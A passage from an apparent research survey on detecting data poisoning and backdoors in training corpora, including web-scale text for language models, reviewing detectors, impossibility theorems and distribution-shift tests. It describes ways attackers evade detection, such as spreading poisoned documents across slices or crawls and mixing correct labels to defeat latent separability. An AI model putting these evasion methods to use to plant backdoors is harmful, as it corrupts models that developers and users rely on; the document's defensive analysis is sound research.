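Spectral signatures would find the poison easily if there were only one topic, but with two, the leading direction runs from cooking to cricket, and poisoned pages get the same scores as clean ones. This happens at every poison rate, even though each poisoned page is ten standard deviations from the clean pages of its own topic. K-means would fail too, because it splits the data to minimize the variance within each group, which here means splitting by topic.

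In this example, whitening would divide the topic number by about 10 and leave the poison number almost unchanged, so the poison would stand out again. But a web corpus has thousands of topics, many of them rare. Whitening makes the overall variance equal in every direction, but it doesn't remove small groups. If a legitimate topic is as rare as the poison and its pages are just as far from everything else, SPECTRE would give both the same score.

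The guarantee for SPECTRE's covariance estimate also assumes that clean representations follow a normal distribution and that the defender has on the order of k²/e² examples. With k = 100 and 250 poisoned documents in a billion, that is about 160 quadrillion documents. This figure is pessimistic, because SPECTRE worked on CIFAR-10 with far fewer examples than the formula requires. But those results give no evidence that it would work at a poison rate tens of thousands of times lower.

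### No trusted reference set

Deep k-NN and ASSET both need clean data that resemble the rest of the training set. These are easy to get for CIFAR-10, and Pan and colleagues took their 1,000 images from the official test set, which has the same ten classes. A thousand clean web pages would cover only a small part of the web. Under ASSET, pages on any missing topic would go through only the second training step, as poison does, so many of them would look suspicious. A much larger reference set would cover more topics, but someone would have to check that it was clean.

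Working without a reference set can also make detection less reliable. Chen and colleagues point out that outlier filters of the kind Steinhardt, Koh and Liang analysed in 2017 become much less effective without trusted data to calibrate them. Chen and colleagues' own method needs no trusted data, but whether a class contains poison must then be judged from the clusters alone. One of their checks uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two groups separate. Clean classes scored 0.11 or less and most poisoned ones at least 0.13, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09. Chen and colleagues recommend using a clean dataset to set the threshold if one is available.

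*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) studied a different kind of backdoor, patterns that act as triggers in models that nobody has attacked. It found no usable threshold for the silhouette score, because scores for sets with and without such triggers overlapped, and many of the clean sets scored higher than those with triggers.

### Too little poison, and a model needed first

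The poison in a large corpus may be too rare to affect the directions and groups that these detectors look for. In the example with a single topic, 250 poisoned documents in a billion would raise the variance of the poison number from 1 to 1.000025. The random error in a variance measured from a billion documents is about 0.000045, which is larger than that increase, so the leading direction could point anywhere.

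Anti-Backdoor Learning would set aside the 10 million documents with the lowest loss in such a corpus. At most 250 of them would be poisoned, so it would then train the model to get worse at nearly 10 million clean documents, probably licences, menus and other repeated text. Some poison would never be in the set, such as the gibberish that Souly and colleagues planted, which remains hard to predict even for a model that has learned to produce it after the trigger. The method also compares losses after 20 passes through the data, whereas language models are usually trained on most pages only once or a few times.

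The other detectors that use a network trained on the suspect data need one full training run before screening and another after it. The extra run takes little compute on CIFAR-10 but roughly doubles the compute needed for pretraining. The first run is necessary because the trained network amplifies the trigger. When Tran and colleagues applied their method directly to pixels, the signal was too weak. A ready-made network that was not trained on the poison may not represent the trigger strongly either.

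A smaller model might be enough to screen the corpus for poison. Given Souly and colleagues' results, a model with 600 million parameters might learn the same simple backdoor as one with 13 billion, and processing the same corpus would take about a twentieth of the computing power. None of the detector studies tested screening with a smaller model, and it would help only if that model's representations also separated poisoned examples from clean ones.

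### Data that keep arriving

The standard detectors score an example relative to a fixed dataset. When a new crawl arrives, the averages, leading directions and nearest neighbours change, because the crawl contains new topics and possibly new poison. If the defender recalculates them, old documents get new scores, and a model trained last year may already have learned from some that now look suspicious. If the defender keeps the old averages and directions, harmless pages about a recent event look unusual. An attacker could also spread 250 documents over ten crawls, so that the defender has only 25 to find in each.

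*Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* proposes a defense for a setting where many participants keep contributing to a shared model. The main model learns from everyone's data. In each round, a filter such as SPECTRE estimates which participants are honest, and a second model trains from scratch on their data alone. The second model's training stops early, before it has time to learn a backdoor, and the paper proves that this works in a simplified setting. Retraining from scratch every round is practical for small models, but doing so for a large language model with every new crawl would take a great deal of compute. A web crawl also has no fixed list of participants to filter.

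### Attackers who know the detector

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE all assume that a poisoned network represents poisoned and clean examples of the target class differently. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie et al., 2022) calls this latent separability and confirms that it holds for a wide range of existing attacks. The paper suggests that the separation may arise because the network learns either a response to the trigger strong enough to outweigh everything else in the image, or a separate shortcut for the poisoned examples that ignores their content.

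An attacker can interfere with both. Qi and colleagues added the trigger to some images but kept their correct labels, so the trigger alone no longer predicted the target class. The network had to combine the trigger with the image's content, which made the representations of poisoned examples more like those of clean ones. On standard image datasets, the attack evaded detectors based on latent separability and still had a high success rate, so planting a backdoor doesn't necessarily produce that separation.

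Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, used a similar mixture of correct and wrong labels to weaken many detectors that examine a finished model. They also note that some clean classes are so distinctive that they look like outliers even without an attack. To address this, they suppress the features that a class normally relies on, so that any remaining signal is more likely to come from a trigger. This made several existing detectors more sensitive, but it requires a few clean examples from every class.

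An attacker may not need to know which detector the defender uses. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) studied attacks meant to worsen the overall predictions of models that predict a number. The attacker designed the poison against an undefended model, accepting less damage to make the poison look less unusual. It still got past the leading defences. In some cases the defended model did worse than an undefended one, because the filter also removed useful clean data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues criticize most of these defences for assuming that the defender knows the share of poisoned data, since a wrong estimate can harm a model even when nobody has attacked it.

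Their own defence, BayesClean, doesn't need that estimate. It fits a model that gives an uncertainty for each prediction, and rejects training points according to where they fall within that uncertainty. It improved on earlier defences when the attack was stealthy and the number of poisoned points was large. Poison in a pretraining corpus can be just as stealthy, but an attacker may need only a few hundred documents.

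## Can poison be told apart from ordinary variation even in principle?

All the standard detectors fail against some kind of poison, but this doesn't show that a better detector would fail too. Several researchers have looked for limits that apply to any detector. Each result holds only for particular detectors, attackers and data, and leaving out any of these conditions can overstate it.

### Two datasets with the same files

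Suppose a collection of animal photographs includes 300 cats in hats, all correctly labelled "cat", and no other animal in a hat. The owners may have dressed up their pets, or an attacker may have pasted the hats in so that a model would learn to classify anything in a hat as a cat. If the files are the same either way, a detector that examines only the data must treat both cases alike. Flagging the hats is a false alarm in the first case, and ignoring them misses the attack in the second. Even a randomized detector would flag the hats with the same probability in both cases, so its true positive rate on this pair of datasets equals its false positive rate.

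Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cats in ImageNet photos without changing any labels, and the trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when a test image contained a hat. They also note that adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ImageNet model classify the picture as "tennis ball", even though nobody planted that trigger.

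Khaddaj and colleagues' argument applies to every detector that sees only the data, but only when the poison could plausibly have arisen naturally. A dataset could naturally contain three hundred photos of cats in hats, but it is much less plausible that 250 unrelated pages would all break into gibberish after the same odd string. The argument also rests on examples, not a proof.

*Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) does give a proof, but for a different kind of data. The proof concerns software that learns to control a machine from stored sensor readings, some of which an attacker can alter. Suppose the records show 5 for sensor A and 2 for sensor B. Sensor A may really have read 5. Or sensor A may also respond to the quantity B measures, and may have read 7 before an attacker subtracted B's value from the record. If the attacker does this at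 every time step, the altered records are identical to unaltered records from a different machine. Knowing that the attacker changed only one sensor's records doesn't help, because the defender doesn't know how the sensors relate to each other.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every detector needs an assumption about the data or the attack. Spectral signatures and similar methods assume that poisoned and clean examples are separable in the model's latent space. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, which rules out triggers such as a hat, or that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones, which some clean-label attacks violate. Some defences with proofs assume that a model can do well using only features that occur in more examples than the attacker can poison, but many useful features are rarer than that.

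Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an example, such as containing a hat. Let g(k) be the average output, on held-out training examples with the feature, of models whose training data contain exactly k other examples with it. A higher output means more confidence in the example's label. The feature's strength is

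s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

or how much one more example adds. If the trigger occurs in p examples and the models train on random halves of the data, the trigger's strength at k = p/2 must exceed that of every other feature that also occurs in p examples. This is a reasonable assumption for a working backdoor, because g must rise from a low value without poison to a high one with it. And if some other feature is stronger, an attacker could use that as a trigger instead.

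To measure strength without knowing the trigger, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, then estimated how much each training image raises the output on every other image. Poisoned images should strongly raise the outputs on one another, so the detector looks for the group with the largest mutual effect. The researchers prove that this group is exactly the poisoned set if the estimates are accurate enough and the trigger is stronger than competing features by a large enough margin. Finding the group exactly takes too much computation, so in practice they used an approximate search and deleted the highest-scoring 10% or 20% of the images.

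They tested eight attacks, four of them clean-label, that poisoned 1.5% to 10% of the images. After the deletion and retraining, the trigger lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in every case. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. So clean labels alone don't violate the assumption, but some clean-label attacks probably do. In gradient matching, the poisoned labradors share no trigger, and the model would classify them correctly anyway, so adding more of them should hardly change its output on the rest. In skewed selection, the feature is something like a brand name, which needn't be a stronger feature than other names.

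The assumption can also fail when there is a lot of poison. In one dirty-label attack that poisoned 5% of the images, a random half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned images. That was enough for the model to learn the backdoor completely, so one more image made no difference. As a result, measured strength separated poisoned from clean images with an AUC of only 61%. Training on random subsets of 30% instead raised the AUC to 99%, but a defender who doesn't know how many images are poisoned wouldn't know which subset size to use.

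Very rare poison causes a different problem, because a web corpus must also contain a vast number of innocent features, such as product names, page templates and licence clauses, that each occur in about 250 documents. Some may be stronger than the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues' example of a strong feature is a rare dog breed, which a model learns quickly from a few pictures. A detector that removed the strongest features could delete much of the corpus's material on obscure subjects. It would also need an estimate for every pair of documents, or 10^18 estimates for a billion documents.

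### No detector for every attack

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, treat detection as guessing the result of a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, all n training examples come from the clean distribution P, and if it lands tails, they come from the mixture P_e, in which a share e comes from the attacker's distribution Q. A detector that guesses at random has an error rate of 50%.

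A detector's accuracy depends on the information it has. If it is given both the clean distribution P and the poison distribution Q, it can compare how probable the data are under each, and no other test has a lower error rate. Pichler and colleagues' main theorem covers a detector that is given P exactly but not Q. They assume that the two distributions differ greatly, with some property's frequency at least 1 − b higher in poison than in clean data, where b might be 0.001. They prove that if the number of possible examples is infinite, no such detector can guarantee an error rate below 50%, however large the dataset. The same holds for a detector that has only a sample of clean data, with or without the trained model, because it has less information.

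The proof relies on the attacker having a secret. Suppose clean documents are random strings, with 10^30 equally likely possibilities. The attacker secretly picks 10^27 of them and draws all the poison from that list. A clean document has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being on the list, while a poisoned one is always on it. Someone with the list could easily detect a poison rate of 1% in a billion documents, because about 11 million of them would be on the list instead of 1 million. Without the list, all the documents look like random strings, and the only possible clue is the attacker drawing the same string twice, which has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of happening.

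The theorem therefore shows that every detector fails against some attacker on some clean data, but not that any particular attack on web text is undetectable. Random strings are nothing like web text. This distinction matters because another result, the conformal separability theorem, seems to contradict this one.

Pichler and colleagues also construct an attack that defeats a given detector and does harm. Their data are points in a plane, divided into two classes. The detector projects each point onto one fixed direction and tests whether the results follow the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the direction can relabel and move points without changing this distribution. With half of 150 points poisoned, the test found nothing unusual (p = 0.24), but a classifier trained on the data learned a different boundary.

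### The exception for small alphabets

The theorem has an exception when the number of possible examples, K, is small. (Pichler and colleagues call the set of possible examples the alphabet.) To guarantee an error rate of at most a, a detector that knows P but not Q needs at least roughly

n = √(bK ln(1/(2a)))

examples. The table shows their results for b = 0.001 and a = 10%.

| Dataset | Possible examples | Examples needed, at least |
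|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | 2 × 10^6 | 10 |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | 3 × 10^13 | 100,000 |
| Adult (census records) | 7 × 10^21 | 1 billion |
| MNIST | 10^1888 | 10^942 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10^7398 | 10^3697 |

Text is no better than images. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens, so the formula gives more than 10^233 examples.

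A defender could shrink the alphabet by sorting documents into, say, 100 categories, then compare the counts with those expected. Pichler and colleagues prove that comparing counts works with enough documents. For 100 categories, an error rate of 10% and poison that falls only into categories with no clean documents, their condition requires about 380 million documents at a poison rate of 1%. At 250 poisoned documents per billion, it requires about 600 quadrillion. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer documents might be enough. Sorting also hides any poison that falls into the same categories as clean text, which is what a clean-label attacker would aim for.

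### What clean samples can teach a detector

In out-of-distribution detection, a program trains only on ordinary examples and must then recognize examples from another source. Pichler and colleagues prove that if this task is learnable for a given set of possible clean and poisoned distributions, a detector with enough clean examples can do almost as well as one that knows both distributions, and that the converse also holds. But each example in this result is a whole dataset, so the defender of a web corpus would need many clean crawls to train a detector.

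A detector can't always learn to tell foreign examples from ordinary ones. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that this is impossible without restrictions on the distributions, and conclude that no single algorithm should be expected to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that it can be impossible even if ordinary and foreign examples never overlap. It becomes possible if the two always stay a minimum distance apart, although there may be no fixed number of ordinary examples that is enough in every case. There is such a number if the ordinary examples also lie within a region of limited size. Clean-label attacks may violate the assumption of a minimum distance.

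New detectors still aim to work without information about the attack. *SCR* (2026) describes one that uses a small set of clean, labelled images and doesn't require the trigger, the poison rate or the target class. This is consistent with Pichler and colleagues' theorem because *SCR* considers only backdoors with a single target class in image classifiers. The theorem implies that some attacks would defeat this detector if there were no restrictions on the attacker or the data.

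Pichler and colleagues also object that almost all published tests of defences use only models with backdoors and so can't measure how often a defence raises a false alarm on a clean model. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, suggests that natural weaknesses in clean models may cause such false alarms.

### Spare capacity in the model

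Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, ask when a backdoor is possible. Suppose each example has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct label is the sign of x₁. In the clean data, x₂ is always 0, so a classifier that uses the sign of x₁ + wx₂ gets every clean example right for any weight w. An attacker can therefore take negative examples with x₁ = −1, set x₂ to 5 as a trigger, and label them positive. Any w above 0.2 fits both the clean and the poisoned examples, so the backdoor works.

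If the clean data filled a whole disc around the origin, any w other than 0 would misclassify some clean examples, so the classifier would have no room for the backdoor. Manoj and Blum call this room memorization capacity. It is the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a classifier could label arbitrarily while still being right on essentially all clean data. They prove that a backdoor is possible exactly when the available triggers can produce at least one such set.

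Their theorem covers dirty-label attacks on two-class problems, where the learner always picks a rule that fits all the training data. In that setting, the number of poisoned examples needed doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, as Souly and colleagues later found in language models. But unlike in the language model experiments, the theorem's guarantee requires more poison when the learner can choose from a richer set of rules. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that one example can be enough for some simple models when the attacker knows only general facts about the data, such as its size and range. The paper doesn't consider whether a filter would catch that example, and describes provably undetectable poisoning as an open problem.

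Manoj and Blum prove that, under certain conditions, finding a training method that resists backdoors without detecting the poison is nearly the same problem as filtering the poison out. If at most a third of the data is poisoned, and a filter removes enough of the poison while keeping nearly all the clean data, training on what remains gives a model that resists every allowed trigger. Conversely, a training method that tolerates a poisoned share of up to a third can be turned into a filter for data with half that share.

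The conditions are demanding. The defender must know the full set of possible triggers, though not which one the attacker used, and must be able to train against the worst of them. The triggers must not change any example's correct label. A defender can write down the set of possible triggers when they are small changes to an image's pixels, but for text the set would have to include every phrase, topic and style that an attacker might use. Manoj and Blum also exclude clean-label attacks from their analysis, so the equivalence may not hold for them.

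### Can a trigger be like a password?

Pichler and colleagues' theorem doesn't require the poison to do harm. A model trained on random strings from a secret list might learn nothing useful to an attacker. If harmful poison has to contain a pattern that a model can learn, perhaps a defender can learn the pattern too.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a model learns a backdoor's trigger rule only from the labels of poisoned examples, a defender could learn the rule too, given equally many examples correctly marked as triggers or non-triggers. An attacker might want the backdoor to respond to a large family of triggers, chosen by a rule that only the attacker can work out, much as only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid digital signature. But the defender could run the same training procedure that was used on the model, so a rule too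 hard for the defender to learn this way would also be too hard for the model.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, the attack's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. With a much harder secret, both stayed at chance.

A defender with a billion unmarked documents doesn't have the examples that this proof requires, and finding them is the original problem. Kaneko points out that reconstructing a trigger rule is different from detecting that a backdoor exists. The proof also excludes poisoned inputs that an attacker has optimized against the secret rule.

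In model poisoning, the attacker trains the model and so has more options than in data poisoning. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that such an attacker can plant a backdoor in many networks so that the finished parameters have almost the same distribution as honestly trained ones. Even someone who can read every parameter can't detect the backdoor.

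### Hiding an attack makes it weaker

A poisoner also faces a practical trade-off between keeping the poisoned model undetected and having the attack survive repair. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) measured both, with a detector and a repair method that each use a small set of trusted images. The table shows some of the results for a trigger that is a tiny picture of an apple.

| Dataset | Attack | Poisoned images | Attack success rate | AUC for detecting poisoned models |
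|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Dirty-label | 5 | 69% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dirty-label | 20 | 99% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean-label | 750 | 60% | 81% |
| ImageNet | Dirty-label | 100 | 3% | 57% |
| ImageNet | Dirty-label | 4,000 | 93% | 96% |

More poison made the attack more successful and harder to repair, but also easier to detect. The clean-label version was easier to detect than a dirty-label attack of similar strength, probably because it needed much more poison. On ImageNet, the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues was almost undetectable, with an AUC of 55%, and succeeded 46% of the time. Repair using about 31,000 trusted images, 2.5% of the training data, cut this to 2%. An attack that split its trigger into eight pieces survived repair but was easy to detect.

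Lukas and Kerschbaum found no poisoning attack that both escaped detection and survived repair. They call this trade-off fundamental, but their evidence is experimental. It covers a small number of attacks on image models, mostly against one detector and one repair method, and for ImageNet they trained only three models per setting. An attack such as *Checkerboard*, which needs only 20 images on CIFAR-10, might be both harder to detect and harder to repair. An attack that controlled the training process was both, with a detection AUC of 66% or less and a success rate of at least 75% after repair.

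### Information the attacker can't change

These results rule out a universal detector that could find any poison in any dataset by examining the data alone. Detection may still be possible with additional information about the data or the attacker.

The two sets of cat photographs look identical to a detector only if it has nothing but the pictures and labels. Upload records might show that one set came from 300 owners over ten years and the other from one new account in a single night. These records help only if the attacker can't forge them. In the setting Shinohara and colleagues study, the controller can under some conditions reconstruct part of the original data exactly, provided the attacker can't reach certain sensors' records and the machine's new readings are clean. They also mention that a long enough period without attacks could make detection possible. For web data, a copy of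 a page archived before the attack might serve the same purpose.

Knowing how an attack must work can also help the defender. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) analyses a game in which the attacker changes a function's output on one input, the trigger, and the defender tries to recognize that input when it arrives. The attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. With this restriction, the defender can succeed if the functions come from a class simple enough to learn efficiently. The paper also shows, under a cryptographic assumption, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all functions that circuits of reasonable size can compute.

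A defender can also look for harm instead of an attacker. Apart from randomness in training, identical datasets produce identical models, so a hat pushes the model towards "cat" no matter who put the hats there. A developer who doesn't want that can test for it and add pictures of dogs in hats, without learning whether anyone attacked. The developer still has to think of testing hats and decide which associations are unwanted, since a model is supposed to associate tennis balls with the label "tennis ball".

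## Can tests for distribution shift find poison in a mixed and changing corpus?

Poison affects a model only if it changes the distribution of the training data. If an attacker's examples followed exactly the same distribution as the clean ones, adding them would be no different from collecting more clean data. A defender could therefore look for this change without guessing the trigger or the attacker's aim. This requires comparison data, such as last year's crawl or a collection known to be clean.

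### Comparing two samples

A two-sample test measures how much two sets of examples differ and compares the result with the difference that chance would produce. One common measure, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), uses a kernel, which is a function k that scores the similarity of any two examples. *Kernel Mean Estimation by Marginalized Corrupted Distributions* (2021) gives the usual estimate of its square:

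MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are different examples from the first set, and y and y′ are different examples from the second. Suppose the kernel is 1 for two pages on the same topic and 0 otherwise. If the first set is half cooking and half cricket, and the second is 60% cooking and 40% cricket, the three means are 0.5, 0.52 and 0.5, so MMD² is 0.02 and the MMD is about 0.14. This kernel distinguishes pages only by topic. *Kernel Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2022) describes more sensitive kernels, for which the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

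Another approach is to train a classifier to tell which of the two sets an example came from, then test it on examples it hasn't seen. If its accuracy is clearly above 50%, the sets differ.

Neither measure can detect very rare poison in a whole corpus. At a poison rate of e, the MMD between the poisoned and clean distributions is e times the MMD between the attacker's examples and the clean ones. With similarities between 0 and 1, it can't exceed 1.4e, or 0.00000035 for 250 documents in a billion. With the topic kernel, chance differences between two clean samples of a billion documents each are nearly 100 times as large. A kernel that counted only near-copies as similar would be less noisy, but it would mostly find duplicates, which curation pipelines already remove. The best possible classifier would be right 50.0000125% of the time, but chance moves its accuracy on a billion test documents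 by about 0.0016 percentage points.

Such tests are more promising on smaller batches of data, where poison can make up a larger share. *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests* (2020) proposes running them on incoming data before a model learns from it. Versions that need little computation compare one feature at a time. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) assumes that a defender can check how often each feature occurs, but not how often features occur together, because that takes exponentially more computation. An attacker could evade single-feature tests by making two features occur together more often without changing how common either one is.

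### A guarantee for attacks that work

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) presents the Conformal Separability Test, which comes with a mathematical guarantee. The test relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the examples is equally probable. This holds for independent draws from one distribution, but not for a series of crawls whose subjects change from month to month.

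The defender compares data from a time when the source is known to have been clean with a later, suspect version. They train a model on each version to score how badly a label fits an input. For each label a new input could have, the defender computes a p-value, which is the share of examples whose own labels fit at least as badly as that label fits the new input, counting the new input itself. If 9 of 999 known examples fit their labels at least as badly as a new picture fits "speed limit", the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.01.

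The p-values for a stop sign with a sticker might look like this:

| Label | p-value, clean version | p-value, suspect version | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Speed limit | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.01 |

The test result is the largest number in the last column, 0.02. If the defender's threshold is 0.05, no label is plausible under both versions, so the defender flags the picture.

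If the two versions were independent and each was exchangeable, the probability of this would be at most 1 − (1 − 0.05)², or 9.75%. Esfandiari and colleagues call an attack effective on an input if the attacker's label is implausible under the clean version and is the only plausible label under the poisoned version. No label can then be plausible under both, so their theorem that every effective attack is detectable follows closely from the definition. The theorem holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power.

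They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign photographs, using a small coloured patch as the trigger. These are the results with a threshold of 0.05:

| Dataset | Poison rate | Attack success rate | Triggered pictures missed | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69% | 48% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98% | 6.4% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
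| GTSRB | 0.002% | 1.5% | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 88% | 27.5% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 1% | 100% | 1.7% | 0% |

The test missed few triggered images once the attack worked well. But the poison rates are lower than the share of images the attacker altered over the whole of training, because the researchers chose new images to poison in each of the 100 or 200 passes through the data. Even when the two versions were the same clean data, the test flagged 9.8% of the triggered CIFAR-10 images, so the patch alone made some images look unusual.

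The test also worked on a clean-label attack. Esfandiari and colleagues trained 100 pairs of clean and poisoned models, using gradient matching to poison 1.1% of CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded 35% of the time. The test missed 9% of cases and raised false alarms in 3%.

All these error rates are for pictures held back from training. In the patch experiments, half of those pictures carried the trigger, and in the gradient-matching experiment, the researchers tested the images the attack had targeted. A defender who doesn't know the trigger or the target has no such picture to test until an attacker uses one. The experiments don't show how well the method would find the poisoned examples in the training set.

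This also explains why the theorem doesn't contradict Pichler and colleagues' result that no detector can be guaranteed to beat chance against every attack. Their detector has access only to the data and perhaps the trained model. In the example with random strings from a secret list, someone with a string from the list could compare how a clean model and a poisoned one respond to it. Their result also covers poison that does no harm, which the theorem excludes.

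The test would be difficult to apply to web text because it requires a finite set of labels, a source known to have been clean and a model trained on that clean version. Esfandiari and colleagues don't know how much clean data the test needs. Their formal definition also leaves out attacks that add genuine examples to create a false association, so the theorem doesn't cover skewed selection.

### Innocent changes

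An alarm from the test shows that the data changed in a way that affects the model, but not whether an attacker caused the change. A fashion for putting hats on cats, for example, could set it off just as an attack would.

On the web, such changes happen constantly. Suppose a topic grows from 1% of pages to 1.01% between two crawls of a billion pages each. That difference of 100,000 pages has a z-score of about 22, which is overwhelming evidence of a real shift, but the cause could be something harmless, such as a football tournament. The more data a defender has, the smaller the harmless changes the test detects. *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2024) notes that, with enough data, a standard kernel test flags any difference, and proposes a version that tolerates differences up to a limit chosen in advance. But a limit loose enough to allow a month of ordinary change on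 the web would also let through 250 poisoned documents in a billion.

Smaller systems have the same problem. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) considered detecting poison by looking for an unusually common label, but the labels in its clean training data were already very uneven. *Online AutoML* (2026) ran a standard drift detector on models that monitor networks of connected devices. When an attack flipped labels, the alarms didn't clearly coincide with the altered examples. The paper warns against treating drift as proof of poisoning.

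Some innocent changes recur regularly enough that a test can remove them by comparing matching periods. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) describes a search for leaks in a water network that compared pressure readings from successive periods. With one-day periods, the detector picked up weekends, when people use water differently. With one-week periods, each containing one weekend, it mainly picked up the leak. A defender could likewise compare a December crawl with the previous December's, which would remove the effect of Christmas but not that of an election or a new product.

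The baseline may also contain poison. If the old data have a poison rate of r and the new data a rate of e, the difference between them is (e − r)(Q − P), where P and Q are the clean and poisoned distributions. An attacker who has posted at a steady rate for years therefore produces no difference. Nafshi and Makar (2023), in *Partial identification of kernel based two sample tests with mismeasured data*, found that the usual MMD estimate is unreliable when some examples from one group have been put in the other, so they calculate upper and lower bounds on the true distance instead. A defender can use these bounds to judge how much difference contamination could conceal, but not whether the data are contaminated.

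Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't fix a poisoned baseline. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a classical limit. If a share e of the data can be anything at all, no method can guarantee an estimate of the clean average with an error much below e, even if the clean data is normally distributed and the sample is unlimited. The poison causes a shift of ed, so unless d is large, the error in the baseline can be about as large as the shift the defender is looking for. The limit disappears for normal data if the outliers are just shifted copies of clean examples, but an attacker has no reason to use only such copies.

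### Splitting the corpus into slices

A defender can test each topic or source separately, so that poison concentrated in one of them makes up a larger share of the documents tested. For example, a corpus of a billion documents could be divided into 100,000 slices of 10,000. If all 250 poisoned documents fall into one slice and score 3 standard deviations above the clean average, the earlier formula gives z = 250 × 3/√10,000 = 7.5 for that slice, compared with 0.02 for the whole corpus.

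With 100,000 slices, chance alone will produce some high z values, the largest typically near √(2 ln 100,000), or 4.8. If the defender uses 4.8 as the threshold, a clean corpus has about an 8% chance of producing any false alarms, so a z of 7.5 is strong evidence. If the defender had to estimate the slice's normal average from 10,000 older documents, that z would fall to 5.3, still above the threshold.

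But an attacker can avoid detection by spreading the poison out:

| Slices with poison | Poisoned documents in each | Expected z in each | Chance that a poisoned slice exceeds 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 7.5 | 99.7% |
| 2 | 125 | 3.75 | 27% |
| 5 | 50 | 1.5 | 0.2% |
| 25 | 10 | 0.3 | less than 0.01% |

The attacker doesn't need to know exactly how the defender divides the corpus, because comments on 250 unrelated websites would be spread over many sources and topics. A backdoor can be spread this way because its trigger can go into pages about anything. Belief manipulation is harder to spread, since pages meant to change a model's view of a medicine have to mention the medicine. Dividing the corpus by topic would put these pages in the same group, but if they are accurate and well written, they may score much less than 3 standard deviations above the average.

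Innocent changes can cause false alarms in slices too. A z of 7.5 corresponds to a change of only 0.075 standard deviations in the slice's average score. If ordinary events moved the averages of just 1% of slices that far in a month, the defender would have 1,000 false alarms, covering 10 million documents, for each attack.

### Comparing a page with its own past

A better baseline for a page is an earlier copy of the same page, because its topic, language and style usually stay the same. Graf and colleagues propose comparing crawls this way and treating pages with new user-submitted content as riskier, but they didn't test the idea. The comparison would also flag legitimate discussions, which gain comments all the time. Many crawled pages have no earlier copy, and an attacker who builds a new site can poison it before a crawler first visits.

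The fingerprint check for image datasets is the closest approach in use, but it also rejects many harmless pictures. Holding back copies of Wikipedia until editors have corrected them is still a proposal.

Graf and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to pages that accept comments from anyone, but they didn't test this idea either. By their counts, such pages make up only about 0.8% of a crawl, so the developer would lose little data. Searching only those pages for poison would not help much. A billion documents would include about 7.8 million of them, and if all 250 poisoned documents were among them, z would rise from 0.02 to 0.27. Keeping one in ten of these pages would leave about 25 poisoned documents, but the attacker could offset this by posting ten times as many comments.

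Counting pages by publisher would work better against an operation that publishes on its own websites, such as the Pravda network, whose presence in Common Crawl grew rapidly. But a successful new magazine might grow as fast, so someone would still have to find out who runs the site.

Graf and colleagues' third proposal is to separate comments from the rest of the page during text extraction. A developer could then filter comments by separate standards, such as quality or age, instead of deleting them all. A planted comment should stand out more when comments are scored separately than when the whole page gets one score. The researchers haven't tested how well a separate filter would distinguish a planted recommendation from a sincere one.

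### Finding examples to trust

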